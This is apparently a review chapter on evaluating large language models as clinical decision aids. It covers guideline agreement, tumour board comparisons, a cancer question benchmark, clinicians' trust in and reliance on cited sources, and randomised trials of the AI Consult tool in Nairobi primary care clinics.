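*Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence* (Lu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured guideline agreement and doctors' agreement on the same cases. The patients were in intensive care and at high risk of respiratory failure. They could get either high-flow oxygen through the nose or noninvasive ventilation, in which a machine pushes air through a tight mask. A statistical model trained on past patients proposed one of the two treatments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked the proposal against summaries of two guidelines and made its own recommendation.

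Three critical-care physicians reviewed 20 cases that the team had chosen to be varied and challenging. They found that 19 of Claude's recommendations (95%) matched the guidelines, but agreed with only 13 (65%). Part of the gap comes from disagreement among the physicians, who individually agreed with 17, 14 and 15.

Claude's explanations contained wrong information in three cases, all clinically significant, and left out something important in six. The physicians rated harm for 11 cases with errors, although those two counts add up to nine at most. They rated the likelihood of harm as low in seven cases, medium in three and high in one. They judged that the errors could cause severe harm or death in two cases, lesser harm in five and no harm in four.

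In some disagreements, Claude's recommendation fitted the guideline criteria but missed a reason not to use a mask, such as vomiting blood, confusion or right-sided heart failure. The team had put little emphasis on contraindications because doctors have to check many of them at the bedside. In several other cases, either treatment was acceptable. Twenty hand-picked cases can't be used to estimate how often a model makes such errors, but a score based on guideline agreement alone would have left out nearly all of the physicians' objections.

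### Survival when the treatment matched the model's advice

Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should judge medical AI by what happened to real patients after treatment. They consider guidelines too coarse to serve as the truth about treatment, because guidelines often hide uncertainty and differences between patients.

Outcomes are hard to interpret when doctors chose the treatments. In the respiratory study, Claude recommended nasal oxygen for 205 patients. Of the 188 who got it, 24% later needed a breathing tube, compared with nine of the 17 (53%) who got a mask instead. Doctors may have chosen the mask for those 17 patients because the patients already looked sicker.

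The same problem affects a much larger study. *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used records of 13,614 Korean patients diagnosed with liver cancer between 2008 and 2020. Three models received each patient's data and American and European guidelines, and each picked one treatment. The team then compared survival between patients whose actual treatment matched the model's choice and those whose treatment didn't.

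The table gives hazard ratios, adjusted for recorded differences between the patients. A hazard ratio is the death rate in the matched group divided by the death rate in the mismatched group, so a ratio below 1 means the matched patients died at a lower rate.

| Model | Treatments that matched | Early stage | Intermediate stage | Advanced stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 31.1% | 0.743 | 1.008 | 1.650 |
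| Gemini 2.0 | 32.7% | 0.902 | 1.150 | 1.586 |
| Claude 3.5 | 26.8% | 0.849 | 1.058 | 1.483 |

With ChatGPT 4o, matched patients had a death rate about 26% lower in the early stage and 65% higher in the advanced stage. In the intermediate stage, only Gemini's result was statistically significant.

No patient was treated on a model's advice, and patients whose treatment matched that advice differed from the start from those whose treatment didn't. The results therefore don't show that the models' advice prolongs life in early cancer or shortens it in advanced cancer. In the early stage, the models often recommended surgery, while doctors often chose gentler treatments for patients with weak livers, so the mismatched patients were older and had poorer liver function. In the advanced stage, the matched patients were sicker. With ChatGPT, 62.4% of them had cancer that had spread beyond the liver,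 compared with 23.7% of the mismatched patients. A match could also mean that both doctor and model chose only supportive care, which doctors tend to give to patients who are close to death.

Adjusting for recorded differences moved both of ChatGPT's ratios closer to 1, from 0.626 to 0.743 for early-stage disease and from 2.271 to 1.650 for advanced-stage disease. Differences that the registry didn't record, such as frailty or whether a surgeon could reach the tumour, may explain some or all of the remaining distance from 1.

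Yang and colleagues suggest that the models followed guidelines strictly while doctors adapted treatment to the patient. That is plausible, but they compared the models' advice only with the doctors' treatments, so they didn't test whether the advice followed the guidelines. They also prompted each model to fill in a treatment column in a spreadsheet of patients, so the models may have applied a few simple rules to every row instead of weighing each case.

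### The guideline and the tumour board as yardsticks

In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.4's and doctors' recommendations with the guidelines. They gave the model the relevant guidelines and the records of 30 German patients who had just had surgery for cancer of the pancreas, stomach or bowel. The model answered three times per patient, and the majority answer counted. A surgeon separately worked out what the German guidelines recommended.

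GPT-5.4 and the hospital's tumour board each matched the guideline fully in 21 cases (70%), but not in the same 21:

| | Board matched the guideline | Board deviated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 matched the guideline | 17 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 deviated | 4 | 5 |

Judged by guideline agreement, the model and the board are therefore equally good. Nine of the board's 30 decisions also count as failures by this measure, which is hard to believe of a panel of specialists. Krollmann and colleagues argue that such deviations aren't automatically mistakes, because they may reflect other illnesses, the patient's individual risks or what was feasible.

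The model and the board may also have deviated on the same difficult cases, but the evidence for this is weak. Two independent judges who each matched the guideline 70% of the time would both match it in about 15 of 30 cases, not far below the observed 17. The pattern by stage is clearer. GPT-5.4 matched the guideline in all ten stage I cases but in only five of ten stage II cases, where chemotherapy after surgery is often optional. Six of the 14 major deviations in single runs were recommendations for further treatment that the guideline left optional. Some of these may be reasonable choices that differed from the surgeon's.

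In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues (2026) used only the tumor board's decisions as the standard. They tested Gemini 2.5, a general model, and MedGemma 27B, a medical one, on the cases of 300 bowel cancer patients at a Turkish hospital. They ran MedGemma at two settings of temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. Two senior board members rated each recommendation for agreement and safety without knowing which model had written it.

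| | Gemini 2.5 | MedGemma, temperature 0 | MedGemma, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully agreed with the board | 81.7% | 57.0% | 62.3% |
| Disagreed with the board | 10.7% | 21.7% | 19.7% |
| Safe | 83.7% | 62.3% | 62.7% |
| Harmful | 2.3% | 12.3% | 14.7% |

Only Gemini received guidelines, so the results don't allow a fair comparison of general and medical models. They do show that closer agreement with the board doesn't always mean safer advice. The higher temperature significantly improved MedGemma's agreement with the board but didn't make its advice safer. At least 25 of Gemini's 32 outright disagreements with the board weren't rated harmful.

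Other disagreements look like real overtreatment. At temperature 0, MedGemma recommended chemotherapy intended to support a cure for 49 of the 84 patients whom the board had decided only to monitor. But the study had no guideline standard, so it can't show whether the board or the model was closer to the guideline.

High agreement with a board can also be easy to achieve. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (2026) compared models with a board on cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. The models generally agreed with the board in about 60–70% of cases. The board had chosen chemotherapy for 77 of 107 patients, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched the board's type of treatment 72% of the time.

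### What the 42% boundary measures

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* reports that nine models, released between June 2025 and April 2026, all failed on 845 of 2,005 cancer questions (42.1%), so even a perfect method for choosing among their answers would have failed on those questions. The best single model on guideline questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 37.2% of them correctly.

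The 42% is not the share of patients who would get a bad plan. A program graded the answers, and it gave all nine models partial credit on 481 of the 845 unsolved questions, though usually very little. For about 84% of the guideline questions, the expected response was to ask for more information before acting. There are no doctors' scores for comparison, and newer models may solve some of the unsolved questions.

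The total also combines two different tests. The 1,586 guideline questions are about what the American guideline recommends at a particular point, and 35.7% of them were not solved by any model. The other 419 come from published reports of bowel cancer cases, and the reference answer is the treatment that the patient's doctors gave. Of these, 66.4% were not solved by any model.

Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so many of these doctors had probably departed from standard treatment. A model that recommended the standard treatment would be marked wrong on the case question, even though the doctors' choice would have failed a guideline test. The low scores on case questions therefore measure how well models reproduce particular decisions, which weren't necessarily the best ones. Two oncologists checked 80 unsolved questions and both judged the reference answer wrong in only two, but just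 three of the 80 were case questions.

A plan can agree perfectly with a guideline passage that doesn't apply to the patient. For 21.7% of test questions where the guideline offered several options at one point, no model chose correctly. That figure was 77.2% when the patient had to move to a different part of the guideline.

Models that scored well on guideline questions didn't always do well on cases. GLM-5 ranked third of nine models on guideline questions but last on cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first on guideline questions, but it had the highest rate of recommending a drug that the case's reference answer ruled out (6.0% of cases).

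### When a justified departure looks like an error

A patient with several diseases may need a plan that departs from the guideline for one of them. For the 70-year-old with osteoarthritis and an eGFR of 28, a plan with no NSAID tablets could be sensible even if a gel had failed. A checker with only the osteoarthritis guideline and no rule for conflicts between guidelines might report the tablets as a missing treatment.

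A plan may also depart from a guideline because of the patient's preferences. If a patient doesn't want to attend a weight-management clinic, leaving out the referral respects her decision. A checker can't distinguish this from an oversight unless someone has recorded her refusal.

A plan may also depart from a guideline because the guideline has changed. The German guidelines for bowel and stomach cancer changed during Krollmann and colleagues' study, so the team judged each case by the edition in force on the day the board met. Using the newest edition throughout could have led the team to count correct decisions as deviations, much like the edition mismatches in the cardiology audit.

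The opposite mistake is to accept outdated advice because the argument for it is convincing. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a drug for urothelial cancer, which affects the lining of the urinary tract. The European guideline dropped the drug in 2025 after its US approval for that cancer was withdrawn. A model trained on older text could still recommend it and cite evidence that supported its use under the earlier edition.

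National guidelines differ even when they draw on the same research. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) compares American and German-language guidelines on osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Both aim to treat people at high risk of fractures, but they assess that risk differently. The American guideline combines bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while the German-language one uses bone density, sex, age and about 50 other variables. A patient near the threshold could qualify for treatment under one guideline but not the other.

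### Why unexplained departures still deserve a flag

These examples show why a checker shouldn't treat every departure as an error, but they don't justify ignoring departures. A doctor who departs from a guideline may know something that isn't in the record, such as how frail the patient looks, whereas a model has only the information it was given. If a model's plan departs from the guideline without stating a reason, there is little basis for assuming that the departure is justified.

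Krollmann and colleagues suggest using models to flag cases that need closer review by the board. In their study, flagging every case in which GPT-5.4 deviated from the guideline would have picked out nine of 30, including five in which the board had also deviated. Such flags would usefully prompt a doctor to look again, even where the plan was sound, but a correction loop that acted on them automatically might undo a justified deviation.

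The reason an AI gives for its advice also needs checking. *Multidimensional Evaluation of Guideline-Based Generative Artificial Intelligence Responses in Traditional Chinese* (2026) tested three AI systems on Ménière's disease, an inner-ear disorder that causes attacks of dizziness. Only one answer, from Grok 3, conflicted with the American guideline. It suggested considering positive pressure therapy after other treatment had failed, although the guideline recommends against this therapy. The answer included a detailed explanation and references, and it wrongly credited the advice to the guideline.

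A checker can test the reason "no NSAID tablets because her eGFR is 28" by looking up the 70-year-old's eGFR in her record and the advice on kidney disease in a drug reference. If the plan left out the tablets without comment, the checker should request an explanation.

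## What clinicians do with a checked plan

Usually a doctor reads the plan, its flags and guideline links, and the explanation the checker requires, and then decides what treatment the patient gets. Researchers have seen clinicians both accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject correct advice (under-reliance), depending on whether they were answering test questions or treating patients.

### Showing the source of every claim

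The Munich claim-level checker links each statement in an answer to a guideline passage. Adams, Marx and colleagues tested in a randomised trial how this kind of display affects clinicians' trust in AI recommendations for cancer treatment (*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, 2026). The 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings, an average of 21 each.

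The trial compared a baseline with traditional ways of making AI advice transparent, and with recommendations split into single claims, each linked to its source guideline. The share of clinicians expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5% with the linked claims. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between two average ratings divided by their standard deviation) was 0.94 for the linked claims and between 0.25 and 0.50 for the traditional methods. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random rating of a recommendation with linked claims would be higher than a random baseline rating about 75% of the time, compared with 57–64% for the traditional methods.

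The study measured clinicians' trust in the recommendations, so a clinician who came to trust a bad recommendation because of its links would raise the score as much as one who came to trust a good recommendation. The headline figures don't separate these cases, so they don't show whether the links helped clinicians tell good advice from bad. This matters because the Munich checker missed about half of the errors in most of its tests, and it also attached links to claims it wrongly accepted.

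### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) looked at right and wrong advice separately in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a multiple-choice question and shows the passages it used. It has no separate checker, but the reader sees an answer with sources attached, much the same as with the Munich system.

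Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each, making 736 decisions in total. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, which came from the open model Llama-4 Scout. They judged whether each cited passage supported that answer, then kept or changed their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

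Chanda and colleagues used two measures of reliance, each limited to cases where the physician's choice could make a difference:

relative AI reliance = times the physician switched to CORA's right answer ÷ times the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right

relative self-reliance = times the physician kept the right answer ÷ times the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong

An ideal reader would score 100% on both. Someone who always copied CORA would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. The physicians scored about 64% and 65%, but the results depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

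| | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A source seemed supportive | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No source seemed supportive | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

Visible sources therefore seem to help readers when the advice is right but make them less critical of it when it is wrong. The evidence for this harm is thin because it comes from 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals for self-reliance are wide (17–53% with apparent support and 79–100% without), but they don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

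A bigger problem is that the study did not randomise how well the passages appeared to support CORA's answer. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the answer, so those already inclined to switch may have rated them more generously. Physicians who were unsure about a hard question could also have been more likely both to find the passages convincing and to switch. To settle this, Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only share their topic.

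The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without sources, and none that simply got a second try. A second try alone probably explains little of the gain, because the study's counts imply that all 110 corrections came where CORA was right, and that where CORA was wrong, none of the 44 initially wrong answers was corrected.

Among the disagreements in the table where a source seemed to support CORA's answer, CORA was right in 121 of 144, so accepting the answer was usually the better choice. Overall, the physicians were, if anything, too reluctant to accept CORA's answers. CORA was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so they would have scored higher by copying every answer. But doctors review the plan to catch the system's errors, and a doctor who copies every answer can't do that.

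### Why a checked plan may be harder to doubt

The errors left in a checked plan are likely to be those where the retrieved passage looks right. Chanda and colleagues warn that a source can cover the right disease and drug but lack the evidence that settles the question. In the cardiology audit, the checker accepted a threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline had 170. A doctor who opened the link would find a passage on the right heart rhythm and could easily miss the difference.

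The draft for the 70-year-old with osteoarthritis contains an error that is harder to catch. Suppose the checker links "start naproxen tablets" to NICE's advice to consider tablets when creams and gels have failed. The link is genuine, but it supports the tablets only if the draft is right that diclofenac gel didn't help. In fact, the patient never had the gel. The doctor would have to open her record to find that out, and nothing in the NICE passage suggests doing so.

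CORA's physicians didn't see which guideline or textbook a passage came from, because the team didn't want the source's reputation to affect their ratings. A doctor in a clinic would see NICE's name, which could make a bad recommendation even harder to question.

The timing of the advice may matter too. CORA's physicians committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a doctor reviewing an AI-written plan often sees the plan first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Experienced primary care physicians resisted the AI's mistakes better than less experienced users did.

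Wrong advice can mislead doctors even when it cites no sources. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious planted errors. About 70% of each group consulted the model, and the group with planted errors did significantly worse. All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, so training of that length isn't enough to prevent the problem.

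Chanda and colleagues suggest testing displays that warn when retrieval was weak, or that distinguish a passage that proves a claim from one that is only about the same subject. They also suggest requiring an explicit check before a doctor changes an answer.

### A checker in live care

The best evidence from working clinics comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluates AI Consult, a tool that Penda developed and studied with OpenAI.

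Each time a clinician finishes a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, AI Consult has GPT-4o review what the clinician has written. GPT-4o's instructions include a summary of relevant guidelines. A green signal means no concern, and a yellow signal is a warning the clinician can choose to open. A red alert interrupts the clinician with a message they must acknowledge, but they can then leave the decision unchanged.

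From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

The paper's summary gives the relative fall in errors and the number of visits needed to avoid one error. Together, these imply approximate error rates, because the absolute fall is 1 divided by the number of visits:

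| Type of error | Relative fall | Visits per error avoided | Implied rate without the tool | Implied rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% | 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% | 48% |

Even with the tool, nearly half of the visits had a treatment error by the raters' standard, which also covered patient education and follow-up. Some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care, since the raters saw only the records and the tool prompted clinicians to complete them. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% drop in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings.

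The study found no clear benefit to patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Only about 39% of patients answered the calls.

### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

At first, AI Consult changed clinicians' decisions very little. Penda also ran the tool for the comparison group without showing clinicians the alerts, so it could measure how often visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts, although Penda's reviewers thought the alerts were generally good.

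Penda then coached clinicians, appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, and showed each clinician how their responses to alerts compared with their peers'. The rate of unresolved alerts fell substantially. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool, because the share of visits that triggered a red alert in the first place fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

Timing was another obstacle. Clinicians found it awkward to reverse a plan they had already explained to the patient, and those who wrote their notes late got the alert after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda also had to make red alerts harder to trigger, because an early version interrupted clinicians too often about missing details of the patient's history.

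Before using language models, Penda built fixed decision trees for some common conditions into its record system. Within 12 months, adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, though other quality programmes were running at the same time. The decision trees worked well for the conditions they covered, but they couldn't handle the variety of cases clinicians see in a day.

### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

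A later trial at 16 Penda clinics, whose results appeared in June 2026, focused on patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which again used GPT-4o. This time the officers had no extra incentives to use it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a harmful event such as a missed diagnosis.

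Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. These rates need adjusting because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show a benefit. There was no sign that the tool caused serious harm, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

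Experts rated the treatment plans in the AI group as more appropriate, with odds of a better rating about 1.7 times as high. But the trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use, incorrect malaria prescriptions or treatment of newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents the model cost to run.

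The trial also shows how clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts. An expert panel judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of cases and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28.4%. Since the advice was usually good, most of the unjustified responses were probably under-reliance, including many where the clinician followed only part of the advice.

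Measuring outcomes at 14 days can miss some of the benefit. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her find signs of a heart defect in a baby she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Such a case could matter a great deal to one family but barely change the average 14-day outcome. We can't tell from a single story how often this happens.

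### What carries over to AI-written plans

AI Consult checked decisions made by people, so its results don't show how well a checker would work on plans written by a model. Treatment errors occurred in about half of visits, which gave the checker many real errors to flag. If a model made far fewer errors, a higher share of the checker's alerts would be false alarms, which could lead doctors to ignore even more of them. GPT-4o is also less likely to share a clinical officer's mistakes than another language model's.

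The practical lessons about timing, thresholds and coaching probably apply to AI-written plans too, but doctors using those plans may not under-rely on the checker in the same way. A clinical officer who overrides an alert is usually defending a decision made after examining the patient. A doctor who starts from an AI-written plan has no earlier decision to defend, and may accept both the plan and the checker's approval too readily.

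A brief search found no trial that tested a guideline checker on AI-written plans and measured patient outcomes. The nearest study in live care was *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, which examined the feasibility of using AI recommendations at a German clinic. Two small models received patients' details before the tumour board met and wrote recommendations. They were instructed to follow German guidelines first, then European ones, with American guidelines only as a supplement, but they didn't have the guideline text. The study didn't test the effect of a second pass to check the recommendations.

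A trial of a checker's effect on patients would probably have to be very large. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Under similar assumptions, detecting a fall of one fifth, from 2.0% to 1.6%, would take more than 50,000 patients.
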